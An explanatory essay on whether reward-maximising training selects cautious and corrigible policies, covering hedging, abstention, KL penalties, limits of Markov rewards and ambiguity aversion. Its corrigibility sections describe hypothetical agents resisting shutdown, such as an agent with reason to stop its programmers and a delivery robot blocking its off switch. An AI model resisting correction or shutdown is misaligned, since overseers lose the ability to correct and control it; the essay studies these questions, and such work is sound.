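# Whether reward-maximising training selects the cautious and corrigible policies a model can represent

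## Being able to represent a policy and being trained into it

Reinforcement learning trains computer systems by trial and error. The system acts, a scoring rule assigns the result a number called the reward, and the training procedure changes the system so that it takes high-reward actions more often. Engineers use this method to train robots and game-playing programs, and AI companies use it to turn language models, which at first learn only to continue text, into assistants that answer questions and carry out tasks. People often want such systems to show restraint, for example by admitting ignorance instead of guessing, or by stopping promptly when the operator asks. A large neural network can express this behaviour. Whether training for reward makes it habitual is a separate question, which researchers have studied for both caution under uncertainty and acceptance of shutdown.

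Okumura (2026), in *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution*, gave four commercial language models six short business stories, each describing a correlation that the data could not show to be causal. In one, firms that adopted AI had labour costs 15% lower on average, but they may also have differed from other firms in size and industry. The models named a specific reason for doubt in 92 to 100% of their answers when asked for an academic examination of the causal relationships, but in 7 to 18% when asked for advice to present at a management meeting, based on the same data. After a one-sentence follow-up asking them to reconsider from the perspective of causal relationships, the share rose to between 73 and 100%.

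The experiment has weaknesses. One of the four models tested, Claude Opus 4.7, also scored all the answers, although Okumura's own blind scoring of 50 of them agreed with it in 90% of cases. Both of the prompts that produced caution mention causal relationships, which comes close to asking for the doubt directly. In the advice condition, five of the six stories produced only one cautious answer among their 200 answers, and the remaining cautious answers all came from the sixth, whose prompt asked how the firm should judge the matter. Okumura suspects that training for helpfulness suppresses the caution, but the experiment cannot confirm this because it varied the prompts and not the training. It does show that a model with the same weights can produce both the confident memo and the objections to it.

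### Representable, available, selected

A *policy* is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. For a language model, the situation is the text so far, and the action is the next token (a word or piece of a word) or, on a coarser view, the whole answer. A policy is *representable* if some setting of the network's weights, the adjustable numbers inside it, would make the network follow that policy. Behaviour is *available* if the present weights can produce it, which a suitable prompt or a reading of the model's internal states may reveal. Behaviour is *selected* if the model does it by default after training.

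Which policies a model can represent depends only on its architecture. A network that receives only the current camera image and has no memory cannot represent the policy "turn back if you have been here before", whatever its weights. The architecture of a language model with randomised weights can represent everything that a trained copy will later do, but the model can do almost none of it before training.

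*Internal Knowledge Without External Expression* (2026) shows a less trivial gap between the two, in small language models that had learned only from text. The models had higher perplexity on unfamiliar material, meaning they found it more improbable, so their weights held some information about what was familiar. The study then asked the models direct factual questions, drew 30 answers to each and counted phrases such as "not sure". No model in any language hedged significantly more on unfamiliar questions. A model trained on Classical Chinese even hedged more on familiar questions (8.3%) than on unfamiliar ones (3.5%), because classical authors profess ignorance as a courtesy and the model had learned these phrases together with the familiar topics. A better prompt might still have drawn out the right behaviour. A single successful prompt is enough to prove that a behaviour is available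 to a model, but failed prompts can't quite rule it out, however many are tried.

Okumura's models can represent a policy that training did not select. The same is true of the reasoning models in *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025), which represent internally that a problem has no solution but still output one.

The number of times a model abstains does not show whether it abstains because its answers are likely to be wrong. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, put short factual questions to 12 checkpoints (saved states of a model's weights) from four openly published model families. With no instruction about uncertainty, the checkpoints abstained, meaning that they declined to answer or professed not to know, on 4% of questions on average. Adding one line that told the model to reply with only its answer or with "I abstain" raised that to 54%. But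 when Moon also told the models to answer only above a certain probability of being right, raising that threshold from 50% to 90% changed abstention under the same format by less than one percentage point. The added line had made the words "I abstain" available, which is different from making available a policy of abstaining when, and because, an answer is likely to be wrong. *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty* (2025) reports that an extra answer option can also make a model abstain on problems it is able to solve.

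Psychometricians who study AI make a related distinction between capabilities, what a system can do, and propensities, what it tends to do. *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (Romero, Li and colleagues, 2026) provides tests for 28 propensities, including risk aversion and the tendency to answer as an expert without the expertise. Each test item has a range of suitable propensity levels, so a system can fail by being too cautious or too bold. In *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026), propensities predicted differences in task performance between systems with similar capabilities. Capability here is close to available behaviour, and propensity to selected behaviour. Neither term covers what the same architecture could do with other weights, and a propensity score does not show whether the reward, the starting model or chance produced the tendency.

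### What training does

In reinforcement learning the *reward* is the number that the system receives after an action or at the end of a task. The *return* is the total over a whole episode, often with later rewards counted for somewhat less. If r₁, r₂, r₃ and so on are the successive rewards and γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1, the return is

G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

Training adjusts the weights to raise the average of G over the situations that arise in training and the actions the policy takes in them. Situations that never arise in training are not part of that average.

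Language models usually begin reward-maximising training late, after they have learned to imitate text. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) describes the typical sequence. In *next-token pretraining*, the model learns from an enormous body of text to give high probability to whichever token comes next. It is scored only on predicting the text, not on being useful or right. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) argues that this alone creates pressure towards confident errors about facts that the text mentions only once. *Supervised fine-tuning* then trains the model to imitate a smaller set of example answers. The next stage is *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), in which people compare answers, a second model learns to predict their preferences, and its predictions supply the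 reward. A more recent addition is *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards* (RLVR), where the reward comes from a check that a program can run, such as whether a sum is correct or code passes its tests.

Kirichenko and colleagues followed one series of models, Tülu 3, through such a sequence, starting from the 8-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3.1. The preference stage learned directly from the comparisons, without a separate reward model. The architecture stayed the same, so differences between the stages cannot come from what the network can represent. Abstention on questions that have no proper answer improved overall with this later training, though not where the question lacked essential context, and the RLVR stage made it worse. The comparison covers only one family of models, and each stage changed the data along with the kind of reward, but it is still fairly direct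 evidence of training moving weights towards a behaviour and away from it again within a fixed architecture.

In RLHF, and often in RLVR, developers also subtract a *KL penalty*, a cost for moving away from a reference model, usually the model as it stood before this stage. Kullback-Leibler divergence measures the distance between the two models' output probabilities. Writing π for the policy, π₀ for the reference and β for the strength of the penalty, training then raises

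average return − β · KL(π ‖ π₀).

Here, *training objective* means everything that enters this quantity: the reward function, the experience over which training averages it, and any penalty. Two delivery robots with identical reward functions therefore have different training objectives if one practises only in dry weather and the other also practises in rain. The objective alone does not determine the outcome, because training starts from particular weights and stops after a finite number of steps.

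### Hedging and corrigibility

A *hedged policy* gives up some reward in the most likely case to do better in others. For example, a walker might take an umbrella when the sky is mostly clear. An artificial agent may hedge by abstaining, asking a question, gathering information before it commits, keeping its options open, or randomising so that no single mistake ruins it.

A *corrigible policy* accepts correction and shutdown by the people responsible for the system and does not act to prevent them. The term's standard definition in AI safety comes from Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, who require at least four things of a corrigible agent:

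1. It tolerates, and preferably assists, its programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off.
2. It does not attempt to manipulate or deceive them.
3. It tends to repair safety measures, such as a shutdown button, when they break, or at least tells the programmers about the breakage.
4. It preserves the programmers' ability to correct it or shut it down, even as it modifies itself or creates new systems.

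An agent can be cautious because it is uncertain about its goal and still resist correction. Soares and colleagues give an example in which programmers build an agent to maximise the inner satisfaction of all humans and leave it uncertain about what satisfies them. The agent has good reason to investigate carefully, perhaps by comparing opiates with stimulants. If the alarmed programmers try to shut it down, it also has good reason to stop them, because drugging people counts as success under its goal as written. It is uncertain about what satisfies people, but not about whether satisfaction was the right thing to maximise. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017) argues more generally that systems which learn human values may disregard a shutdown command when the set of values they consider possible leaves out the true ones.

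A policy that is corrigible but not cautious is easy to build. A trading program could stake the whole account on the most likely outcome of every trade, never check its data, and still halt as soon as its operator presses stop. Soares and colleagues observe that making a simple program obey a button is straightforward, and that the difficulty begins when an agent is capable enough to consider disabling the button or talking the operator out of pressing it. Evidence that a training method yields cautious agents is therefore not evidence that it yields corrigible ones, or vice versa.

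Accepting shutdown is also only part of corrigibility. One early proposal, utility indifference, gives an agent a compensating reward on shutdown, so that it loses nothing when someone presses the button. *Human Control* (2023) points out that such an agent still has no reason to keep the shutdown equipment working or to avoid building successors that resist correction (conditions 3 and 4). Much later work deliberately addresses less of corrigibility. In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad (2026) considers only requirements close to condition 1, starting from a version by the philosopher Elliott Thornley. In that version, the agent shuts down when someone presses the button, tries neither to prevent nor to cause the press, and otherwise pursues its goals competently. Without the competence requirement, the problem would be trivial, because an agent that never does anything is easy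 to switch off. Thorstad drops the ban on causing the press, since an agent that is about to do great harm might do well to invite its own shutdown.

These definitions also differ in that a policy describes what the agent does, whereas Soares and colleagues hope for an agent with no incentive to resist. They regard an agent that would resist if it could as a bad design, even while it behaves well.

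### More reward, less, or the same

Whether training favours a restrained policy depends first on how its average reward compares with that of the alternatives. Suppose a language model's best guess at a question is right with probability 0.4. If a right answer scores 1 point and both a wrong answer and "I don't know" score 0, guessing averages 0.4 points more than abstaining. *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) trains models under a rule that subtracts λ points for a wrong answer and still gives 0 for "I don't know". With λ = 1, guessing averages 0.4 − 0.6 = −0.2 points, so abstaining scores higher. With λ = 2/3, the two choices tie. In general, guessing scores higher when the probability of being right exceeds λ/(1 + λ). *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) proposes telling the model the rule in terms of a confidence threshold t, with a penalty of t/(1 − t) for a wrong answer, so that guessing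 and abstaining tie when the probability of being right is t.

Which policy the reward favours depends as much on the policies the model can represent as on the penalty λ for wrong answers. Suppose that λ = 1 and that the model has a 0.8 chance of answering correctly on half of the questions and no chance on the other half. Always guessing earns an average of −0.2 per question, and always abstaining earns 0. Guessing on the easy half and abstaining on the hard half earns 0.3, but the model can do this only if it can distinguish the two halves. If it can't, the same reward favours abstaining on every question.

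The same comparison applies to shutdown. A robot that earns a point for every parcel it delivers loses points when someone switches it off mid-round, so if it can block the switch while losing few points, accepting shutdown earns less than blocking it. A large enough penalty for blocking the switch makes accepting shutdown earn more. If nobody uses the switch during training and the robot has no occasion to tamper with it, a policy that would accept shutdown and one that would resist it earn identical returns. Which policy the robot learns then depends on its initial weights, a penalty for moving away from them, or chance variation in the training run.

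## What maximising reward removes, keeps and leaves undecided

How far training moves towards the policy with the higher average reward depends on the starting point, the length of training and any penalty in the objective. A formula for the average helps to separate these influences. Let R(s, a) be the reward for taking action a in situation s, and let F(s, a) be the expected number of times that the policy π does so in an episode, with later occasions discounted. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, write the expected return as

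J(π) = Σ R(s, a) · F(s, a),

where the sum runs over all pairs of situation and action. Suppose a delivery robot reaches the same junction ten times a round, and takes the safe road seven times for 0.9 points each and the short road three times for 1 point each. Ignoring discounting, its expected return is 7 × 0.9 + 3 × 1 = 9.3. The formula has no separate term for caution, so a cautious habit raises J only if it leads to actions with higher rewards.

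### Why the best policy need not randomise

Suppose the agent observes everything about its situation that affects what happens next, the odds in the environment stay fixed, and each reward depends only on the current situation and action. Researchers call this a fully observed *Markov decision process*, and such a reward a *Markov reward*. Let Q(s, a) be the expected return from taking action a in situation s and acting as well as possible from then on. If the agent randomises in s, its expected return is at most the average of these Q values, weighted by its probabilities for the actions. An average can't exceed the highest value in it, so the agent can do at least as well by always taking one action with the highest Q. A policy that does this in every situation is deterministic, and no other policy has a higher expected return.

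*On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) shows that a policy is optimal exactly when it only takes actions with the highest Q-value. A policy that randomises can therefore be optimal, but only if the actions it chooses between tie for the highest Q-value. So if a Markov reward makes it optimal to play rock, paper and scissors with equal probability, it makes always playing rock optimal too.

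This argument removes only the need to hedge by randomising between actions. Asking a question or saying "I don't know" is a single action, and a deterministic policy will take it every time if that action has the highest Q-value. The argument also assumes that the agent sees its full situation, and an agent that is uncertain about its environment can have more to gain from hedging.

### How fast training removes a hedge

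Training improves a policy in small steps rather than jumping to the best one. Policy-gradient methods, the usual kind of reinforcement learning for language models, estimate how a small change in each weight would affect the average reward, then adjust the weights slightly to raise it.

Take a single situation with two actions, a hedge that earns r_H and a rival that earns r_R. The network gives each action a score, called a logit, and the softmax function converts the scores into probabilities. With two actions, only the difference between the logits matters. If θ is that difference, the probability of the hedge is

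p = 1/(1 + e^(−θ)),

which makes θ the logarithm of the hedge's odds, p/(1 − p). The average reward is J = p · r_H + (1 − p) · r_R. Since p rises with θ at the rate p(1 − p), the gradient is

dJ/dθ = p(1 − p)(r_H − r_R).

The logit therefore moves in proportion to the reward gap times p(1 − p). The factor p(1 − p) is largest when the two actions are equally likely and close to zero when the policy nearly always picks the same one.

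Suppose the hedge earns 0.9, its rival earns 1.0, and the model initially hedges with probability p = 0.9. If each training step adds exactly the gradient to θ, the first step lowers θ by 0.9 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.009, and p by less than 0.001. The probability then falls as follows:

| Probability of the hedge | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steps taken (approximate) | 0 | 68 | 133 | 198 | 266 | 1,200 | 10,300 |

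The probability of the hedge takes slightly longer to fall by the first 0.1 than by the next 0.3. The decline slows again as the probability approaches zero, and the probability is still above zero after a run of any finite length.

The starting probability of a response can matter more than its reward. A hedge that starts at probability 0.999 takes about 10,000 steps to fall to one half, even though it always earns less than its rival. A hedge that earns 0.1 more than its rival but starts at 0.001 takes about 10,000 steps to rise to one half. If training stops after 1,000 steps, this second model will rarely hedge, even though it can represent the better policy. These step counts are only illustrative, because real training estimates the gradient from sampled answers, shares weights between situations and often rescales rewards.

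### What a KL penalty preserves

With a KL penalty of strength β, training in one situation raises

Σ π(y) r(y) − β Σ π(y) ln(π(y)/π₀(y)),

where y runs over the possible answers and π₀ is the reference model. At the best policy, shifting a little probability from one answer to another brings no gain. The derivative with respect to π(y), which is r(y) − β ln(π(y)/π₀(y)) − β, must therefore be the same for every answer. Solving for π(y) gives

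π(y) = π₀(y) · exp(r(y)/β)/Z,

where Z is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1. With only two actions this becomes

odds of the hedge = starting odds × exp((r_H − r_R)/β).

In the example, the hedge starts at odds of 9 to 1 and earns 0.1 less reward than its rival. At β = 0.05 the exponential factor is e⁻², or about 0.135, and the hedge's probability falls to about 0.55. At β = 0.01 the factor is e⁻¹⁰ and the probability is about 0.0004. Making the penalty five times weaker therefore cuts the hedge's probability by a factor of more than a thousand. The next table adds the cases where the hedge earns the same reward as its rival or 0.1 more, with the same starting probability of 0.9.

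| Penalty strength β | Hedge earns 0.1 less | Hedge earns the same | Hedge earns 0.1 more |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.77 | 0.90 | 0.96 |
| 0.05 | 0.55 | 0.90 | 0.99 |
| 0.01 | 0.0004 | 0.90 | above 0.9999 |

The penalty favours what the reference model already does, whether or not that is cautious. Suppose a hedge gets 0.1 more reward than the alternative, but the reference model uses it with probability 0.001. With a penalty weight of β = 0.05, the best policy still uses the hedge less than 1% of the time. With β = 0.01, it uses the hedge 96% of the time.

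These are the probabilities at which training would eventually settle. On the way there the gradient is

p(1 − p) · [(r_H − r_R) − β(θ − θ₀)],

where θ₀ is the starting value of θ. The term in β grows as the policy moves away from its start, until it cancels the reward gap. Without a penalty, the hedge in the example passes 0.55 after about 125 steps, so a developer who stopped there would get the same policy as one who trained for much longer at β = 0.05.

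Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, found something similar in GPT-3 models. They trained the models against one reward model and scored the results with a larger one standing in for human judges. At a given distance from the starting model, the larger reward model gave the same score whatever the penalty for moving away, so the penalty affected that score much as stopping training early would. They warn that the result may be sensitive to the training settings.

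### Ties and situations that training never visits

With several situations, the gradient also depends on how often each one arises. For a policy that has a separate θ for every situation s, it is

dJ/dθ(s) = F(s) · p(1 − p) · [Q(s, hedge) − Q(s, rival)],

where F(s) is the expected discounted number of visits to s, and the Q values now assume that the agent continues with its current policy. If training visits the situation and hedging there leads to a lower return, the gradient is negative and training removes the hedge. If hedging leads to a higher return, training strengthens it. If the returns are equal, or if F(s) is zero, the gradient is zero and the reward leaves the matter undecided.

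In a tie, a KL penalty pulls the hedge back to its starting probability. Without the penalty, that probability can drift by chance. The simplest policy-gradient method samples an action and makes it more likely in proportion to its reward. If both actions earn 1 point, a sampled hedge raises θ by 1 − p and a sampled rival lowers it by p, before scaling by the learning rate. The average change is p(1 − p) − (1 − p)p = 0, but individual runs drift towards or away from the hedge. Many implementations subtract the average reward first, which in an exact tie keeps the hedge at its starting probability.

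A KL penalty gives no direct protection in situations that training never visits, because developers average it over the same training situations as the reward. Behaviour in unvisited situations can still change, because neural networks share weights between situations. Suppose that any change in θ in a trained situation moves θ in an untrained one by half as much. In the example with β = 0.01, training eventually lowers the trained θ by 10 and so the untrained one by 5. The probability of hedging in the untrained situation then falls from 0.9 to about 0.06, although hedging never reduced the reward there. Training on other tasks could weaken a robot's acceptance of shutdown in the same way if nobody pressed its off switch during training.

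### Policies that no reward singles out

Designers can often settle such matters with a better reward. Skalse and Abate show that for any deterministic policy that depends only on the current state, there is a Markov reward that makes it optimal. One such reward gives 0 for the action the policy prescribes and −1 for any other action.

*On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) tests reward design in a small grid with a goal and a fire, where the agent slips sideways on 35% of its moves. The researchers wanted the agent to learn either of two very cautious policies, which make only safe moves beside the fire and rely on slipping to get past it. Their algorithm constructed a reward that made these policies optimal, and training with a standard method soon produced one of them. With the usual reward of +1 for the goal and −1 for the fire, the learned policies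 were close to the cautious ones but did not fully match them. Constructing the reward required a great deal of prior knowledge, because the researchers first had to specify the acceptable policies in full.

No Markov reward can single out certain other policies. Abel and colleagues point out that two policies that differ only in a state neither reaches have the same expected return from the start, so no reward can make one better than the other. They also prove that no Markov reward can express some *sets* of acceptable policies. For example, a robot might pass two chargers in turn and be supposed to use exactly one, no matter which. If its state records only where it is, a reward that makes "first only" and "second only" both optimal must make using and skipping equally good at each charger, so using both and using neither are also optimal. The designer could fix this by adding the battery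 level to the state. Abel and colleagues also ran random tests on environments with a handful of states and actions. Nearly all the conditions they tried produced sets that no reward could express.

Risk aversion is subject to a similar limit. Skalse and Abate consider a choice between a reliable 5 points and an even chance of 11 points or nothing. The gamble averages 5.5 points, so an agent that maximises expected return takes it. Economists would model a preference for the reliable option by giving each additional point less value than the one before. Skalse and Abate prove that no Markov reward can rescale total returns in this way across all possible histories if the discount factor is at least 0.5. Such a reward may exist for a particular environment, but finding it takes detailed knowledge of that environment, and it could produce different behaviour elsewhere.

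Skalse and Abate reach a similar result for instructions about what an agent *could* do, such as "always be able to return to the start". For any one environment, some Markov reward expresses the instruction, but in general no single reward does so in all environments. Keeping options open as a hedge is an instruction of this kind. The requirement by Soares and colleagues that a corrigible agent preserve its programmers' ability to shut it down also concerns what could happen. Skalse and Abate sketch a learning method for such instructions, but they concede that it arguably can't handle "never enter a state where you would be unable to receive a feedback signal", which presupposes someone else to send the signal.

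These results describe limits of Markov rewards, and a training objective can include other terms, such as a KL penalty for departing from a reference model. If the reference model plays rock, paper and scissors equally often and all three earn the same reward, the penalty makes equal play the only optimum. But *On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) describes a ranking of policies that a Markov reward cannot produce, even with an added term that depends on the policy's own probabilities (regularised reinforcement learning), although a reward machine, which keeps track of what has happened so far, can.

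### How the KL account fares in language models

The KL formula gives the policy that training should settle on, but a real run may stop short of it or change the model in other ways. In *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026) varied the penalty while holding the rest of the training fixed. Their experiment concerned cultural values, so it tests the formula but provides no direct evidence about hedging or shutdown. Each question described an everyday decision with two reasonable answers, such as planning a trip in detail or leaving the itinerary open. For each of six value dimensions, they trained one copy of Llama-3.1 towards each side, with a learned reward model scoring the two answers. They computed the gradient from the probabilities of both answers, so sampling did not affect it.

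The study reports the inverse of the penalty, and its settings correspond to β from 0.2 down to 0.001. The runs came in opposed pairs, so the starting model favoured the side chosen for training on an average of 50% of questions. After training at β = 0.2, the models favoured that side on 52% of questions they had not trained on. The share rose to 69% at β = 0.05 and 90% at β = 0.02, and stayed between 86% and 96% for weaker penalties. This broadly matches the formula's prediction.

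Under the strongest penalties, some models kept the starting model's preference even when trained against it. This can be consistent with the formula. In one such case, the typical reward gap was 0.42. At β = 0.1, that gap multiplies the odds by e^4.2, or about 67, which is too little to overturn a starting preference of 100 to 1.

Dierking and colleagues also tested very small reward gaps by training some reward models on data in which only 55% of the comparisons favoured the chosen side. The typical reward gap between the two answers was then at most 0.01, and on new questions the reward models scored the majority's answer higher only about two times in three. The formula implies that with a weak enough penalty the model will choose whichever answer scores higher, however small the margin. At β = 0.001, the trained models favoured the majority's side on 70% of questions, close to the reward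 models' own rate.

Each setting had only one training run, so small differences between settings may be due to chance. The measurements are also questionable because they compare the probabilities of the two answer letters, which became much less likely during training. The starting model gave these letters 91 to 95% of its probability, but after training the average was between 13 and 41%, depending on the penalty. The objective compared the two answers only with each other, so it did not stop both from becoming less likely.

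The KL account explains *steerability*, the ability to argue for or choose a given side when the prompt asks for it, less well. A weaker penalty moved the default in free-text answers further towards the trained side, but the loss of steerability grew with the length of training. At every penalty setting, the loss was small after 48 updates and larger by the end. The models trained with the weakest penalty ended up among the most steerable.

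In the same study, though, steerability fell faster under weaker penalties on multiple-choice questions, and also when the researchers trained GPT-4.1 mini directly on comparisons, with no separate reward model. In the GPT-4.1 mini runs, steerability ended above 80% at β = 2 and below 25% at β = 0.05, while the default moved almost completely to the trained side at every penalty strength. The default may have moved even under a strong penalty because the same side won every comparison, and no finite reward gap fits such data exactly.

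The KL formula makes no prediction about steerability, because prompts that ask for a particular side never appeared in training, so the models' answers to them depended on generalisation. When Dierking and colleagues trained Llama-3.1 to imitate one side's answers, the share of multiple-choice questions on which it could answer for either side when instructed fell from 88% to 0.9%. Briefly training the same models to identify which answer matched a described view brought steerability back to 95%, while their default answers stayed on the trained side for 90% of questions. Part of the recovery may reflect the similar wording of the two kinds of prompt, but the network could still represent the behaviour that training had made unavailable, and recovering it did not require giving up the default.

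Dierking and colleagues also propose an objective that preserves a less rewarded view. The developer sets a target share for each view, and training adds a second penalty when the model's shares differ from the targets. In the two-action example, a target of one half for the hedge and a second penalty of strength 0.1 would keep the hedge's share at about 27% or more, however weak the ordinary KL penalty became. In preliminary tests with a Llama 3 model in two settings, the method raised reward on one value dimension while moving the mix of views on another closer to its target.

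## Caution about risk and about unknown odds

The argument that the best policy need not randomise assumed an agent that sees everything relevant about its situation. Suppose instead that an agent has to choose between two slot machines and doesn't know which kind the second one is. The first always pays 0.5 points. The second either pays 1 point every time or never pays, with a 0.4 chance of being the paying kind. An agent with ten turns earns 5 points by staying with the first machine. If it tries the second machine once and then keeps to whichever is better, it earns 10 points when the second machine pays and 4.5 when it doesn't, an average of 0.4 × 10 + 0.6 × 4.5 = 6.7. The trial is a hedge, since the agent loses half a point by making it in the likelier case, where the second machine never pays. With only one turn left, the first machine is the better choice, because the second would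 pay only 0.4 points on average.

Trying the second machine once is the *Bayes-optimal policy* here, meaning the policy with the highest expected reward given a probability distribution (a *prior*) over possible environments. An agent can acquire such a policy without anyone programming the prior into it. In memory-based meta-learning, designers train one network on many randomly drawn tasks without telling it which task it faces, and the network can remember what has happened so far in the episode. After any history, its average reward in training is an average over all the tasks that fit that history, weighted by how likely each one is. Bayes' rule gives the same weights, so a network that maximises its average reward must act as if it were updating its beliefs. Without memory, a network could not act on the result of its trial and could score no more than 5 points.

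*Meta-learning of Sequential Strategies* (Ortega, Wang and colleagues, 2019) sets out this theory, which turns a hard problem of probabilistic inference into one of fitting a function to data. *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents* (Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues, 2020) tested it on prediction tasks and on repeated choices between options with unknown payoffs. The trained agents behaved like Bayes-optimal ones and also computed in a similar way, since one could approximately simulate the other. The paper also shows that Bayes-optimal agents are fixed points of this training, so training tends not to change an agent once it is Bayes-optimal, but this does not guarantee that every training run produces such an agent.

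Reward-maximising training can favour gathering information, or giving up some reward to take a route that lets the agent turn back, when this raises the average reward over the training tasks. But a Bayes-optimal agent won't accept a lower average reward in exchange for a more predictable result, and it treats odds it has guessed the same way as odds it knows.

### Three ways to choose a box

The economist Frank Knight distinguished uncertainty with known probabilities, as in roulette, from uncertainty with unknown probabilities. Researchers now often call the first *risk* and the second *ambiguity*. *Beyond Bayes-optimality* (Grau-Moya, Delétang and colleagues, 2022) illustrates the difference with two transparent boxes of ten marbles each. The player picks a box and receives the payoff of a marble drawn from it at random. A green marble is worth 1, a red one −1 and a white one 0, but the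 player does not know what a blue one is worth.

| Pair | Left box | Right box |
|---|---|---|
| a | 7 red, 3 green | 3 red, 7 green |
| b | 10 white | 5 red, 5 green |
| c | 10 white | 10 blue |
| d | 10 white | 2 red, 2 green, 6 blue |

Let r(o) be the payoff of outcome o and p(o|a) its probability after choosing box a. An expected-value chooser gives each box the value

V(a) = Σ p(o|a) r(o).

A mean-variance chooser also takes account of how widely the payoffs vary:

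V(a) = mean(a) + κ · variance(a).

It is risk-averse if κ is negative and risk-seeking if κ is positive. A worst-case chooser holds a set Δ of possible beliefs and values each box by the least favourable one:

V(a) = min over p in Δ of Σ p(o|a) r(o).

In pair a, both boxes have a variance of 0.84, but their means are −0.4 and 0.4, so all three choosers take the right box. In pair b, both means are 0, but the right box has a variance of 1. With κ = −1, the mean-variance chooser values it at −1 and takes the white marbles, while the other two choosers are indifferent.

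In pairs c and d, the first two formulas require a belief about the blue marbles. If the chooser considers −1, 0 and 1 equally likely for each one, the right box has a mean of 0, so the expected-value chooser is indifferent. The variance of a single draw is then 2/3 in pair c and 0.8 in pair d, so the mean-variance chooser chooses the left box. (Grau-Moya and colleagues give larger variances because they add up all the blue marbles, but the choice is the same.) A worst-case chooser whose least favourable belief is that every blue marble is worth −1 values the right box at −1 in pair c and −0.6 in pair d, so it also chooses the left box.

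| Chooser | a | b | c | d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected value, with the prior | right | either | either | either |
| Mean-variance (κ = −1), with the prior | right | left | left | left |
| Worst case | right | either | left | left |

### Whether a concave reward or a prior would do

These choices suggest an objection to treating ambiguity separately from risk. The mean-variance chooser avoids the blue marbles just as reliably as the worst-case chooser, and even the expected-value chooser would avoid them if its prior made them probably bad. Risk aversion may not need a special formula either, because a designer can make the reward *concave*, so that each extra dollar adds less reward than the one before.

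Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026), a proposal to make AI systems risk-averse about money and other resources, recommends the utility function

u(w) = 1 − e^(−αw),

where w is wealth and α sets the degree of risk aversion. With α = 0.01 per dollar, an even chance of $100 or nothing is worth −100 ln(0.5e⁻¹ + 0.5), or about $38. Economists call this sure amount the *certainty equivalent* of the gamble. The agent prefers a sure $40 to the gamble, although the gamble averages $50. In a reply to a reader, Forethought points out that this kind of risk aversion is compatible with maximising expected utility. So the objection holds for risk, at least where the designer can apply the curve to the whole payoff. Where rewards arrive over many steps, the limits that Skalse and Abate proved still apply.

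The objection fails in the case of ambiguity, for a reason that goes back to Daniel Ellsberg. Suppose one box holds five green and five red marbles, and another holds ten in an unknown mixture of the two colours. A player who wins a prize for drawing green chooses the known box. When the winning colour changes to red, the player chooses the known box again. If q is the player's probability of drawing green from the unknown box, the first choice requires q < 0.5 and the second requires q > 0.5, so no single prior about the contents can explain both.

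A concave reward doesn't help, because with only two outcomes, winning and losing, any reward that ranks winning higher leads to the same comparison of q with 0.5. A penalty on variance doesn't help either, because a bet on a single prize has the highest variance when the chance of winning is even. The worst-case chooser does prefer the even chance to the unknown box. If its beliefs about q range from 0.3 to 0.7, it gives the unknown box a 0.3 chance of winning whichever colour pays.

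Theorists disagree about whether this behaviour is a mistake. Some think an agent that can't settle on a prior is irrational, while others think it makes little sense for an agent to act confidently on a prior it has just made up.

The argument also assumes that the contents of the unknown box do not depend on the winning colour. Suppose that in training someone learns which colour wins and then fills the box mostly with the other colour. An agent that only maximises average reward will then learn to avoid the unknown box in both rounds. Reward-maximising training can therefore produce Ellsberg's pattern, given the right training experience.

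### Changing the experience

Grau-Moya and colleagues produced both kinds of caution by changing what agents experienced in training. The agents were recurrent networks with LSTM memory, trained with the R2D2 method to estimate the return from each action. In the basic task, the left box held ten marbles of one colour and the right box held a random mixture of white, green and red. In the tests, the marbles in the left box were always white. The researchers tested five separately trained agents on all 66 possible mixtures in the right box, with 100 orderings of the marbles in each mixture, for a total of 33,000 decisions per condition.

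To make the agent risk-averse, the training program biased outcomes using the agent's own value estimates. After each choice, it drew ten candidate marbles at fair odds and looked up the agent's current estimate, V, of each one's value. It then gave the agent one of the ten, with probability proportional to e^(κV). When κ was negative, the marbles with the lowest estimates came up more often than they would at fair odds.

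A fair draw from a box with seven green marbles and three red ones earns 0.4 on average. With κ = −1, and ignoring the limited number of candidates, green comes up about 24% of the time and the average falls to −0.52, so a box of ten white marbles becomes the better choice. Grau-Moya and colleagues prove that the rigged average is approximately the mean plus κ times the variance, which here gives −0.44. An agent that maximises its average reward in this rigged world will look risk-averse in a fair one.

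Agents trained with κ = −1 chose the white box most of the time. Larger values of κ made agents more willing to gamble, especially on boxes with highly variable payoffs. Control agents were trained with κ = 0, which leaves the draws fair. They were almost, but not quite, risk-neutral, perhaps because of training noise or because methods of this type tend to overestimate values.

In another experiment, the agents could not see the contents of the boxes and had to learn about them over 20 draws. The effect of κ was similar. When κ was zero or negative, the agents always started with the box that held a single colour, where one draw is enough to reveal the payoff. They were risk-averse but still gathered information sensibly.

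To handle ambiguity, the researchers separately trained 20 networks, each from different initial weights, on white, green and red marbles. The networks largely agree on familiar boxes because they all learned the same task, but nothing in their training made them agree on unfamiliar colours, so the researchers used the spread of their estimates as a sign of novelty. Another network made the final choice using only the average and spread of the 20 estimates for each box. Its training included blue marbles, which the 20 networks had not been trained on. The researchers then tested the whole system on yellow marbles, which were new to every part of it.

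The spread increased with the number of yellow marbles, as intended. As that number rose, agents trained with blue marbles worth −1 avoided the right box more often, while those trained with blue marbles worth 1 or 2 chose it more often. The same pattern appeared when the contents were hidden and the agents had 20 draws.

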